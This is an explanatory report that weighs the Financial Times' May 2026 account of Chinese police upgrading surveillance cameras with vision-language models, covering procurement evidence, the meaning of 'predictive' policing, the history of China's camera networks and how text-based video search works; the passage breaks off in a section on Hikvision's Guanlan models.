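# Language models and behaviour prediction in Chinese policing, as the Financial Times reported in May 2026

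## What did the Financial Times report, and on what evidence?

On 27 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that police forces across China are adding artificial intelligence to the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. The authorities built most of the network in the mid-2010s, and much of the equipment is now ageing. They use the network to watch the public, reduce street crime, improve road safety and suppress dissent. In Xinjiang, a region in the far west, they have also used it to control the Uyghur minority. The article, Eleanor Olcott's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (2026), describes cameras and local servers that can interpret a scene, raise an alert by themselves and find footage from a typed description.

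Olcott opens with her largest claim, that the upgrade gives the state more automated powers to track people, analyse their behaviour and "predict potential unrest in real time". The details she then gives are narrower. Over the past two years, she reports, Chinese companies including the electronics group Huawei and Hikvision, China's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment, have released products that combine image analysis with language models. The manufacturers train these systems to send alerts about erratic driving, crowds building up, people entering places they should not, and behaviour that may come before a suicide, such as lingering by a bridge. With Hikvision's latest products, an officer can also type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching video. The older system could search automatically only if the officer had a picture to match.

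Olcott connects the purchases to a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, who told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Predictive policing means using data to direct police to people, places or events before an offence or disturbance occurs. The South China Morning Post's *China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'* supports this part of the story, reporting that local forces responded to Wang's call by promising to use big data to predict threats.

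The only number of cameras in Olcott's article is 175, for a single town in Sichuan. Machine-written summaries of the article mention 30 million new cameras and a $5 billion pledge, but neither figure appears in it. *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary from The Decoder, which advertises human curation, says local authorities are equipping "millions of old cameras", a count Olcott doesn't give either.

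### What the evidence can support

Olcott worked from procurement documents, interviews with people in the industry, two named outside experts, and a statement from Hikvision. She mentions "more than a dozen" documents in one place and 12 tenders in another, perhaps because some of the documents were not tenders. Either way the number is small, and she does not explain how the newspaper chose the documents.

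A tender is a public document in which an authority states what it wants to buy and on what terms. It is good evidence of what a police force wants and what it is prepared to pay, but weaker evidence that anyone delivered the goods, and no evidence that they work.

Procurement notices like these often don't show whether a purchase went ahead or why it was made. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, collected 76,375 surveillance-related notices that Chinese government and Party offices posted between 2004 and 2020. Of these, 22,061 carried a label showing that a company had won the contract. One purchase can produce several notices, so the rest did not necessarily fall through, but for many of them ChinaFile could not establish what happened. The bidding may have failed, the buyer may never have posted the result, or officials may have taken it down. Many notices gave no reason for the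 purchase. Companies acting as middlemen post the notices and compile the long technical annexes, so a phrase like "abnormal behaviour" may reflect a supplier's catalogue as well as a police plan.

The notices that remain online are also not a fair sample. ChinaFile found only 176 from Xinjiang in years when the authorities there were building surveillance on a huge scale, and it suspects that officials deleted some notices after journalists wrote about them. Twelve tenders can therefore show that several local governments are ordering AI functions, but not how common such orders are across China.

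*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army as a guide to the army's "priorities and ambitions". Police tenders likewise show what the police want to buy, which they may not yet have.

A tender that calls for a system that "detects abnormal behaviour" is not evidence that the system can do so reliably. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) showed short surveillance clips to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and asked whether anything abnormal was happening. When the instructions described abnormal behaviour only in general terms, the model caught fewer than one in five of the abnormal clips in one standard test set. Hikvision's systems are different and may well do better.

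Olcott also interviewed a Hikvision executive, a Hikvision salesperson and others close to the business, nearly all unnamed, who gave details missing from the tenders. These people know what their companies sell and where it goes, and they told her that the first installations are concentrated in crowded city districts, including areas around military sites and government buildings. They also have an interest in making the products sound effective, which makes their less flattering remarks more believable, such as the salesperson's comment that certain authorities balk at the price of new cameras.

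The article says very little about results. Industry executives described an immediate effect in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, but their claim was about labour: the system "saves a lot of time". Olcott quotes no police officer and doesn't give the rate of false alarms, the share of incidents that the cameras miss, or any case in which an alert prevented an incident.

The reporter's two named experts are Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College in California, and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch. Pei describes the weaknesses of the old network, and Wang describes how the purpose of the new one is widening. Both are well placed to judge what the Chinese state is trying to do, but neither vouches for how well the equipment works. Hikvision told the newspaper that its products automate routine review work.

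The article's claim about text search has the firmest support of all its claims, because the manufacturer advertises the function. Hikvision (2025) launched a video recorder called AcuSeek on 9 June 2025, with sample searches such as "white van" and "person walking a dog". The company promised fewer false matches but published no error rate with the launch, so the function's reliability is uncertain.

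The general trend is also well documented. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, finds that the Communist Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to its rule. Rinaldi and Mei see this as a workaround, because Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms are supposed to give the central leadership a better view, though the effort may also create new vulnerabilities. There is therefore little reason to doubt that Beijing wants what Olcott describes, but it is doubtful how much of it AI systems can do, and that depends on the kind of system.

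### Cameras, language models and what runs where

Computer vision software extracts information from images, such as whether they show a person or a car, or the characters on a number plate. Chinese police have used it for faces and number plates since the mid-2010s. A large language model (LLM) is trained on huge amounts of text and can read, classify and write language. On its own, it does not analyse camera images.

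A vision-language model relates images or video to text, so that a sentence can describe or retrieve a picture. Sharshar, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language Models for Edge Networks* that such a model learns to represent pictures and words in one shared space. The model turns each picture and each phrase into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. Hikvision illustrates this with a photograph of a dog in the snow and the words "dog in the snow".

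Press reports tend to call all of this "LLMs in cameras", and the industry encourages the confusion. Hikvision describes AcuSeek on its product page as a "Large Multimodal Model" and then abbreviates that to "LLM". A vision-language model finds the woman in the red hat. The distinction matters because Chinese police also have uses for language models proper, which work on written records rather than camera footage.

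Edge processing means analysing video in the camera or on a nearby local server instead of in a central data centre. Alerts arrive sooner because the footage does not have to travel first, and the police pay less for cloud computing. But large language models need far more memory than a camera has. Sharshar and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a model from 2020, which needs about 350 gigabytes to run. Engineers therefore shrink models before installing them, by removing parts that contribute little, storing the remaining numbers less precisely, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Each of these methods can make the model less accurate.

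They can also run the model on a device with more capacity than the camera. AcuSeek runs in the recorder that stores the footage, and Hikvision sells versions for renovation projects that work with ordinary cameras, including those made by other companies. Olcott found that some local authorities similarly keep their old cameras and replace only the servers behind them, a change that a passer-by would not notice.

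### Four things that go by the name of prediction

The word "predictive" was used loosely long before Chinese police took it up. *Predictive Policing* (Perry, Mcinnis and colleagues, 2013), a guide that became the standard reference, defined the practice as using analytical techniques to find likely targets for police intervention and to prevent crime, or solve past crimes, by statistical prediction. That definition includes working out who committed a past burglary.

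Chinese official usage is looser still. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, credits AI with much of China's growing safety and writes of "predictive crime prevention". Its examples are patrol robots, software that detects signs of fraud such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, and earthquake warnings on mobile phones, none of which forecasts where or when a crime will happen.

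**Detection** is recognising something that is already happening, as a smoke alarm does. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Chinese patent for a system that gives police "advance warning" by flagging an incident as soon as it starts to develop. Police learn of the incident sooner than they otherwise would, but only after it has begun. Early detection can be very valuable, and it is straightforward to measure by counting correct alerts and missed incidents.

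**Anticipation** means predicting what will happen in the next few seconds or minutes from signs that are already visible. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls out between two parked cars is anticipating that a child may follow it. The horizons in current research are short. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate the chance of a collision 0.1 to 2 seconds ahead.

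*Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) reports a test on drone footage of crowds in six scenes, two of which contained dangerous congestion. In one of the two, the warning signal detected every dangerous moment, on average 4.4 seconds before it began, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. In the other, it never went off. Two scenes are too few to judge the method. Four seconds is too short for an officer ten minutes away to respond, but it might be enough to trigger a loudspeaker or close a gate automatically.

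**Forecasting** is stating beforehand how likely an event is at a given place and time, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The estimate rests on past records and general conditions, so nothing needs to be visible yet. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes the best-known police version, an American program called PredPol, which marked boxes about 500 feet across on a map where property crime seemed likely. Such a forecast needs a harder test than an alarm does. Crime clusters in the same few places year after year, so a program is only useful if it predicts crime better than a plain map of last year's crimes.

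**Risk scoring** gives a person, place or event a number based on how dangerous police think it is, much as banks give loan applicants a credit score. Chicago's police scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, as gunman or victim. According to the R Street Institute, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw police attention by 2016. The city dropped the scheme in 2019.

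Zhang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that Chinese suppliers at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 presented devices that they said could assess a suspect's health, mental state and even "risk level". One supplier, Tiandy, claimed over 90% accuracy for a camera that reads heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. That figure applies to reading vital signs and does not show whether a fast pulse marks a dangerous person.

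Scores are the hardest of the four to prove wrong. A forecast that something will happen on Tuesday is wrong if nothing happens that day, but a man with a high score can stay "high risk" indefinitely without ever hurting anyone, and police may take his quiet behaviour as proof that watching him worked.

### Where the report's claims fall

Olcott writes that the new systems are trained to "predict and issue alerts for" certain behaviours. The Decoder's summary uses "detect" instead, which is more accurate for most of her examples. When someone has climbed a fence into a closed area or a car is weaving between lanes, the behaviour is already happening, even if the concern about the car is that it might crash. Crowd alerts register that people are gathering. Olcott does not claim that the cameras predict from a crowd's density and movement whether a crush is seconds away.

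When the system flags someone lingering by a bridge, it has detected only that the person has stood in one spot for a long time. A rule treats this as a sign that they intend to jump, though people also stop on bridges to smoke, take photographs or wait for a friend. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the alert leads a patrol officer to offer a kind word. They may be harder to justify outside a government building, where the person lingering may have come to protest.

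Text search finds past events in recorded footage, so it does not belong on the scale. Olcott's article describes no system that forecasts where crimes or car crashes will occur, and none that gives individuals a risk score, although the directive behind the purchases calls in general terms for predictive policing.

The claim about unrest is the boldest in Olcott's opening sentence and has the least evidence behind it. "Predict potential unrest in real time" could mean that cameras detect a crowd while it is still small, which is detection rather than prediction and fits the products she describes. It could also mean estimating beforehand that a protest is likely at a certain factory next week, or ranking people by how likely they are to organise one. Both would need information that a street camera doesn't collect, such as wage disputes, petitions or messages between workers. Olcott does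 not specify which she means, and nothing in the tenders and products she describes goes beyond the crowd alert.

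## Why could the old network not infer intentions, and why did Beijing change it?

The Chinese police built the old network in layers between 2003 and 2020, and nearly every layer was meant to find people they already had a reason to look for.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, launched the Golden Shield project in 2003 to connect police databases across the country. According to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017), the project was meant to stop police departments from treating the information they collected as their own property. In the 1980s and 1990s, departments discarded what they could not use, or kept it from other departments for fear of helping a rival. In 2004 police chiefs agreed to create intelligence departments to analyse the pooled records. By 2015 these had 28,000 staff, according to one Chinese analyst.

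Skynet, a camera network that began in 2005, covered the cities. Sharp Eyes extended the coverage to the countryside, starting in 2015 according to ChinaFile, or 2016 according to Minxin Pei, the political scientist Olcott interviewed. In *The Sentinel State* (Kuo 2024), an interview that shares its title with his book on Chinese surveillance, Pei explained that the police run Skynet and nobody else has access to it. He said Sharp Eyes belongs to the local political-legal committees, the Communist Party bodies that oversee domestic security, and that local governments, businesses and housing compounds paid for many of its cameras. The police can use those cameras too, though Pei thinks they may be less advanced and less secure.

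Data platforms let an officer look up a person instead of a place. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a newsletter by journalists who used to work in China, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University handbook with screenshots of a police system in Hunan province. An officer could follow someone through hotel check-ins, which arrived in real time, and train journeys, flights, phone calls and bank records. An overview screen counted the former convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities currently in the district, and the system gave a warning when a "high risk" person arrived. The officer needed a login but no court order. The system depended on local police entering the details correctly, which many lacked the training to do.

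### From a face to an officer

Suppose a man wanted for fraud walks into a bus station. A camera at the entrance films him, and software finds his face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers, which should stay roughly the same when he turns his head or the light changes. A computer calculates how similar these numbers are to those for every face on a police watchlist. If any face scores above a set threshold, an alarm goes off. An officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to send somebody.

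Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them. If the software wrongly matched only one traveller in 10,000, a station with 100,000 travellers a day would still have ten false alarms daily. It makes sense to accept more false alarms when looking for a murderer than for a pickpocket, and buyers asked for systems that could treat such cases differently. In one procurement notice collected by ChinaFile, police in Luchuan county, in the southern region of Guangxi, asked for up to five watchlists, each with its own type of alarm. A Party committee in Hangzhou bought a system in 2019 with room for 999 lists and a separate threshold for each.

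Number plates are simpler, because the software only has to read the characters and look them up. Some officials also wanted to use plates to pick out strangers. In 2016 a district of Jinan, an eastern city, sought a system that would recognise any vehicle entering the district for the first time and send the police a "warning text".

Suppose the next man through the station door isn't on any list, but has a knife in his bag and means to use it. The same camera films him, and the same software measures his face and finds no match, so no officer hears about him. The recording goes into storage, perhaps for a month (Beijing's 2019 specifications for a city-wide video platform required at least 30 days). If he stabs someone that afternoon, the police can then use the recording to search other cameras for his face and work out where he came from and where he went.

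This is what Pei meant when he told Olcott that the old system was "reactive" and poor at understanding the intentions of people who were not under explicit surveillance. Two years earlier, he had told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that the system watches known threats and "has no way of predicting or foreseeing unknown threats". Pei used the yearbooks in which local governments report their accomplishments to estimate that the two main watchlist programmes cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, less than 1% of the population.

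Putting more people on the lists would not help much. Minxin Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that adding another 1% of the population could overwhelm the system, because people do most of the watching. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Pei also considers the technology easy to evade, since a mask or hat makes a face much harder to recognise.

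Pei's point applies better to the cameras than to the state as a whole. By his estimate China has up to 15 million informants, and 97% of what they report concerns society at large rather than known enemies of the Party. Local governments also divide neighbourhoods into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols it and reports problems. A neighbour or grid attendant might well notice that a man who is not on any list has begun making threats, which the cameras had no way to detect.

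Two counties in Gansu, in the north-west, were already seeking a system that would calculate a daily score for every person it filmed, with points for actions such as entering an area for the first time, or going in and not coming out again. Their wording was identical, so the idea may well have come from a supplier. Police in Xinjiang went further, with a platform that flags people as risky. But a score like Gansu's measures movement, so a grandmother visiting her family for a fortnight would get points both for arriving and for staying.

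### A patchwork of separate systems

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) found that police could lose track of even someone on a watchlist if that person crossed a county line. The researchers collected some 76,000 procurement notices from the Chinese Government Procurement Network, an official website, and counted what the buyers asked for and who they were. They then looked closely at three places whose notices came with unusually detailed plans: a town in the south, a county in Xinjiang and a district of Harbin, in the north-east.

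The researchers concluded that coordination between the systems was "partial at best" and that their effectiveness was uncertain. Roughly 22,000 notices of awarded contracts listed more than 8,500 government and Party offices as buyers. Most were local police bureaus, each building its own system to meet targets set in Beijing. No single database held all the country's surveillance data. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches alone had at least six separate platforms and databases, including one for fugitives and another for migrants.

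The patchwork was still growing quickly. *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* (McGregor, 2020) cites ChinaFile's figure of a nearly 1,900% rise in procurement orders between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, a third of Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment. Much of this equipment was ordinary. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras that year, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

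In the 2015 policy that launched Sharp Eyes, China's central government complained of inadequate planning and unstandardised networks, and demanded that every camera in key public areas be part of a network. It is hard to tell from purchases whether this happened. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that the group had documented police forces buying equipment to pool their data, but knew much less about whether they had pooled it. In their RAND study, Rinaldi and Mei treat the current turn to AI as another attempt to get round the same fragmentation.

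ChinaFile's data stop in 2020, and some of the gaps may have closed since. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, describe a newer study of the same kind by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group. It draws on more than 300,000 procurement records but covers surveillance only in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

### Earlier promises of prediction

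Police and companies promised to predict trouble long before they could put a language model in a camera server. Around the time of the 2015 policy, officials complained in many documents that people could now easily travel to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally", which made serious crimes and mass incidents (the official term for protests, strikes and riots) hard to predict.

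In 2017 the promises became more specific. Schwarck reports that Meng Jianzhu, who was about to retire as China's security chief, briefed the Party's top leaders that year on using AI to predict threats to social order. The Financial Times reported that CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, was helping the police develop a system to track people's movements and behaviour and assess their chances of committing a crime. The Star's *Beijing to use AI to fight crime*, a short summary of that report, gives no results for the system, which was still in development.

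Police in Harbin's Xiangfang district sought something similar in the same year. Their notice listed one software module to combine a person's phone data, railway tickets and hotel stays, another to trace their money, and a third to map their daily movements, so that officers could spot anything unusual and "intervene in advance". A further module would learn from old case files on terrorism and violence and then "classify and make predictions about all people". Such crimes are rare, so the software would have had to classify everyone on the basis of few cases. ChinaFile established what the police wanted to buy, but not whether the module ever worked. One surveillance expert told the magazine that companies competing for such contracts probably exaggerate what their products can predict.

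By June 2022 such software was on the market. The New York Times' *An invisible cage* described technology that searches data on people's daily activities for patterns and aberrations, "promising to predict crimes or protests before they happen". Five years after the CloudWalk report, this was still a promise. Late that year, protests against the Covid lockdowns caught Beijing by surprise, according to Pei. He blames this partly on timing. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital. Some system may therefore have given a warning that nobody acted on, though Pei mentions none. In 2026 he still described the old network as unable to read intentions.

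### What the minister asked for

Olcott traces the new purchases to a directive that Wang Xiaohong issued in 2024, but she doesn't give its title or month. The closest match is a national meeting of police chiefs on 14 January 2024. According to the official English summary on gov.cn, the central government's website, Wang called for modernising police work and protecting political security and social stability. The summary contains nothing about AI or prediction.

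According to the South China Morning Post, the meeting decided that local forces should make more use of big data, and they responded with pledges to build "new quality combat capacity". Wang had coined the phrase, which echoes "new quality productive forces", the government's slogan for growth through advanced technology. *新质公安战斗力的演进逻辑、内涵意蕴与生成路径* (Zhou, Zhu and Zhu, 2024), published in a police university's journal, defines it as the ability of the police to carry out new missions and tasks under modern conditions. That definition doesn't specify any technology, so a local chief could meet it with almost any purchase. Police in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu, cited as their example a command room from which they watched 494 cameras around one residential compound.

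The ministry's list of risks at the time included phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumours, "harmful" online information and subversion by "hostile forces" at home and abroad, but not random violence in the street. One official told the Beijing delegation to prevent large public gatherings. The police chief of Jiangxi province put political risks first, especially online and at universities, although he also promised to do more about large events and mental health services.

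The drive for new technology began before January. Wang urged police chiefs to develop "smart public security" at a meeting in Hangzhou in November 2023, according to an earlier summary on gov.cn. The central government also began a three-year programme that year to set up innovation centres for police technology. Xi Jinping backed the effort in May 2024, when he told a national police conference to modernise, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges modernizing public security work* (2024).

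### The attacks of autumn 2024

On 30 September 2024 a man with a knife killed three people in a Shanghai supermarket. On 11 November a driver in the southern city of Zhuhai drove into people exercising at a sports centre and killed 35. Five days later a former student stabbed eight people to death at a vocational college in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and on 19 November a driver injured children and adults outside a primary school in Changde, in Hunan. The Zhuhai police said the 62-year-old suspect was angry about the division of property after his divorce. A camera could have recognised his face and read his number plate without revealing this grievance.

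Pei told Olcott that such incidents exposed the limits of the surveillance system. They illustrate his argument well but are less convincing as the reason for the upgrade. The Decoder says Wang issued his directive after a string of violent attacks, while Olcott writes more loosely of a rise in street violence "in recent years" and a push that began in 2024 to tackle it. If the directive was the one from the January meeting, it came ten months before Zhuhai. Wang may have had earlier attacks in mind, such as the one in July 2023 in which a man killed six people at a kindergarten in Lianjiang, in the south. But the ministry did not list such attacks among the risks, and even if Olcott means a later order, the technology drive was already under way.

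The attacks probably affected what Wang asked for when he inspected police work in the north-eastern province of Liaoning on 18 and 19 November, a week after Zhuhai. According to Xinhua's *Senior official urges targeting root causes of security risks* (2024), he ordered a comprehensive search for social conflicts and disputes, so that officials could settle them, and more patrols in public places. He also repeated the call for "new-quality combat capabilities" and asked the police to get better at issuing early warnings. Most of what he ordered, including the patrols and the settling of disputes, was work for people. Xinhua's report mentions no attack, but the timing and the emphasis on disputes suggest a link.

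The killings may also have made more money available for surveillance equipment. Manufacturers brought out the new AI products over the two years before Olcott's article, so many of the orders must have come after Zhuhai. But she cites no tender in which a police force gives an attack as its reason for buying, and she reports other motives that would have existed anyway, such as replacing cameras worn out by a decade of weather.

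### From a police slogan to national policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, included police use of AI in a plan for the whole economy. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for AI in fields from crop breeding to elder care, with its role in public governance to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027. Only part of one sentence covers policing. It calls for more AI in "public security early warning, and public security management", alongside workplace safety and disaster prevention. The Chinese word for security also means safety, so "early warning" could refer to floods or riots. A local police force can still use the plan to present a new camera system as its contribution to a national priority.

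At a national conference on police science and technology on 22 December 2025, Wang called for better top-level planning, Chinese control over the technology, and wider practical use of "digital intelligence", according to the financial news service 智通財經 (2025). At a meeting of police chiefs in Nanjing in July 2026, he asked for "proactive" and "preventive" policing and a project to raise new-quality combat capacity, according to Xinhua's *王小洪在全国公安厅局长座谈会上强调* (2026).

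Policing can be preventive without being predictive. Extra patrols at a school gate, or a mediator who calms a furious ex-husband, may prevent an attack that nobody forecast. The phrase "predictive policing" is Olcott's and does not appear in any of these published accounts of what Wang said. Local police forces made bolder pledges after the January 2024 meeting, and those pledges did mention prediction.

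## How can police find footage by typing a sentence?

Suppose a witness to a theft remembers only that the thief was a woman in a red hat. On the old network, officers could do little with that description, so they worked out which streets she might have taken and watched the recordings. With text search, software does most of this watching, and nearly all of the processing happens before anyone types a query.

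### From a street to a list of numbers

When the woman walks past a camera, software finds her in the picture and cuts out the rectangle that contains her. A ten-second walk filmed at 25 frames a second produces 250 pictures of her, so the software also follows her from frame to frame and keeps only one or a few. In an August 2026 tender, police in Xuchang, a city in the central province of Henan, asked for software that detects and tracks each pedestrian and saves a small picture of the person along with a large one of the scene.

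The small picture goes to an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures. The encoder turns it into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the system stores with the time and the camera. The list is useful only when compared with other lists, so no single number needs to stand for "hat" or "red".

Later an officer types "a woman wearing a red hat". A text encoder, the other half of the model, turns the phrase into a list of the same length. The system compares it with the stored lists, discards the poor matches and shows the rest, best first. Xuchang's police also want to be able to play the ten seconds before and after each picture. An officer still has to decide whether any of the results shows the thief.

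The search is fast because the software does the slow part, processing the footage, in advance. Hikvision's *Livre blanc sur la technologie*, the French edition of its white paper on AcuSeek, says the first answer arrives in under a second. But police can't search footage until the software has processed it. Xuchang's police asked for live analysis of at least 200 cameras, with the option of switching between cameras, and would have to load any other recordings afterwards. They want one graphics card to process those recordings at 100 times normal speed or more, so a day of video from one camera would take about 14 minutes.

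### The arithmetic of a match

The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. For a query q and a clip c, each with n numbers, it is:

cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(c₁² + … + cₙ²))

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the system first scales every vector to length 1, the bottom of the fraction is always 1, so the system only has to do the multiplying and adding on top.

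An example with two numbers per vector can be worked out by hand. The query is (0.6, 0.8), which has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. A clip of a woman in a red cap has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and a clip of a man on a bicycle has the vector (1, 0).

Woman in a red cap: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Man on a bicycle: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The angles are about 16 and 53 degrees. Hikvision gives its threshold as 0.85, so the officer would see the woman and not the cyclist. The scores only rank the clips. A score of 0.96 doesn't mean the clip is 96% likely to be right, and a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

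These techniques are ordinary. Ultralytics, a company that makes vision software, publishes instructions for building a small image search of the same kind, which ranks the images with a single matrix multiplication. The difficulty for the police is the number of images. Xuchang's force wants to search at least ten million pictures of people in an average of one second or less.

Hikvision handles the large volume of pictures by storing its vectors in "binary" form, which probably means one bit for each number. A list of 512 numbers usually takes up 2,048 bytes, but only 64 at one bit each. Ten million pictures would then need 0.64 gigabytes instead of about 20. This loses some detail, so Hikvision adds a second stage, AcuSearch, which refines the results using times, places and other cameras.

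### How the model learns what a red hat looks like

Engineers train the model on a huge number of captioned pictures rather than writing it a definition of, say, a hat. Hikvision says it collects such pictures partly by filtering material from the internet. The best-known training method comes from CLIP, a 2021 model. *Vector Search* (2025), a set of University of Basel lecture notes, credits CLIP with placing text and images in a shared space.

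Four pictures and their four captions can form 16 combinations, of which four are right and 12 are wrong. The training program calculates the similarity of each combination, then adjusts both encoders slightly so that the four right scores rise and the 12 wrong ones fall. After many repetitions with new pictures, the encoders place a photograph of a red hat close to the words "red hat". Hikvision has not published its exact method, but its description of training on image-text pairs fits this one.

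This method lets an officer search for combinations that no engineer anticipated. One of the sample searches in Hikvision's *AcuSeek NVRs for AI Video Search* is "Person dragging a suitcase while smoking". The model doesn't need a category for smokers with luggage if it has learned enough about smoking and suitcases.

### What officers could search for before

Hikvision's *Network Video Recorders* describes how the company arrived at text search. At first, users drew a box on the screen and retrieved whatever had entered that area. Later they could click on a person or car and find the same one elsewhere. Chinese police have searched by example on a very large scale. In an undated list of requirements for a system called City Eye, Shanghai's police asked for a single machine that could compare an uploaded photograph with a billion stored images within seconds. The arithmetic can be the same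 as for text search, except that both vectors come from pictures, so the officer needs a picture to start with.

Olcott's account of the older system leaves out search by fixed attributes, which needs no photograph. One tender she reviewed, from police in Datong, a northern city, was for cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. Software of this type records such attributes for every passer-by, and officers filter the records.

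The form in Xuchang's tender shows the limits of this method. It has three age groups, two hair lengths, ten colours each for the upper and lower body, and six kinds of pattern, from stripes to small flowers. For hats, the only options are yes and no. An officer looking for the woman in the red hat could search for every woman in a hat, then look through the results for a red one. Adding hat colour to the form would require retraining the software.

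Xuchang's police nevertheless want to search by attributes, example pictures and free text in one system, which is more powerful than text search alone. An officer can type a sentence to find a first picture of the woman, then use that picture to look for her on other cameras. The police want the software to match a front view with a back view, a cyclist with a pedestrian, and a person by day with the same person at night. They also asked for a portable kit that compares a face using several companies' algorithms and returns a name and identity number. Officers could therefore start with a six-word description and find the woman's name, provided that some camera got a clear view of her face.

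### Where a language model comes in

Matching a sentence with a picture needs only the two encoders, and the text encoder cannot answer a question or hold a conversation.

A language model is useful when a request includes more than a description of an image. SecurityInformed, a trade publication, gives the example of "red vehicles that exited the East Gate during the last five days", typed into one of Hikvision's platforms. Only "red vehicles" has to match an image. The system gets the dates from the sentence and finds the gate from the names of the cameras. Splitting up a request like this is a typical use of a language model, although Hikvision may use something simpler.

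Hikvision has since introduced an assistant called HIKO in *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026). A user can ask, "Where did the man in the blue shirt go?" and HIKO pieces together his route from video, door records and number plates. Dahua Technology, a Chinese rival, lists separate models for each task in *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future*, with an L series for language and a V series for vision.

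Police in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, want to use both kinds of model to find cameras instead of people. Under their April 2026 tender, which the procurement agent 中瑞岳华（上海）项目管理有限公司 handled, a vision model would label each camera by what it films. An officer planning a patrol or guarding a visitor could then type or say what view they need, and a language model would pick out the right cameras. For a force with thousands of cameras, this may save as much time as using the models to search for a person.

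### The camera, the box and the data centre

The calculations can take place inside the camera, in a box nearby or in a data centre. A camera already needs a chip to turn raw signals from the sensor into an image. According to Olcott, newer chips can also analyse the image, and one person with direct knowledge told her that Hikvision buys them from Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics. Fullhan's *2025 Annual Environmental, Social and Governance Report* mentions "lightweight large models combining cloud and edge", which suggests that the chip does part of the analysis and a larger computer does the rest.

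One of Hikvision's AcuSeek recorders can search video from 64 of the company's AI cameras but only 32 ordinary ones, presumably because the recorder has to do more of the analysis itself with ordinary cameras. A larger server handles 256 cameras of either type, and five of these servers can work together. The replacement servers that some local authorities are buying, which Olcott calls "AI PCs", do a similar job.

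Local processing saves money mainly because vectors are much smaller than video. In their City Eye requirements, Shanghai's police put each face vector at about one kilobyte and a high-definition video stream at four megabits, or 500 kilobytes, a second. They planned for a peak of 4,000 face vectors a second, which would use about as much network capacity as video from eight cameras.

The gain in speed matters more for alarms than for searches. The woman in the red hat walked past hours ago, so it makes no difference if the search for her takes another second.

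Local processing isn't always cheaper, either. Hikvision recommends it for fast responses, but recommends a central installation to lower the cost of running its models. Under both of the 2026 tenders described here, police would do the heavy computing themselves. Xuchang's system would run on servers in the police video network, and Pudong ordered nine servers with at least four AI accelerator cards each. The trade magazine a&s China tested one of Hikvision's text-search recorders and, in *Product testing*, put its price at a couple of thousand dollars, compared with millions for a typical large-model installation.

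Olcott also writes that Fullhan has grown rapidly because of the upgrades, but according to Stock Analysis' *Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics Co., Ltd. (SHE:300613)* (2026), the company's revenue fell by 5.6% in 2025, to 1.69 billion yuan, its third yearly fall in a row. In the 12 months to March 2026, revenue was up 10.2%. The totals for the two periods imply that Fullhan earned about 240 million yuan more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, so Olcott may have been thinking of that quarter. Fullhan also makes chips for cars and smart glasses, so its total revenue doesn't show how much of the increase came from police cameras.

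### Hikvision's figures for Guanlan

AcuSeek is built on Guanlan, a family of models that Hikvision designed for vision, language or both. The recorders run small models that imitate the full ones.

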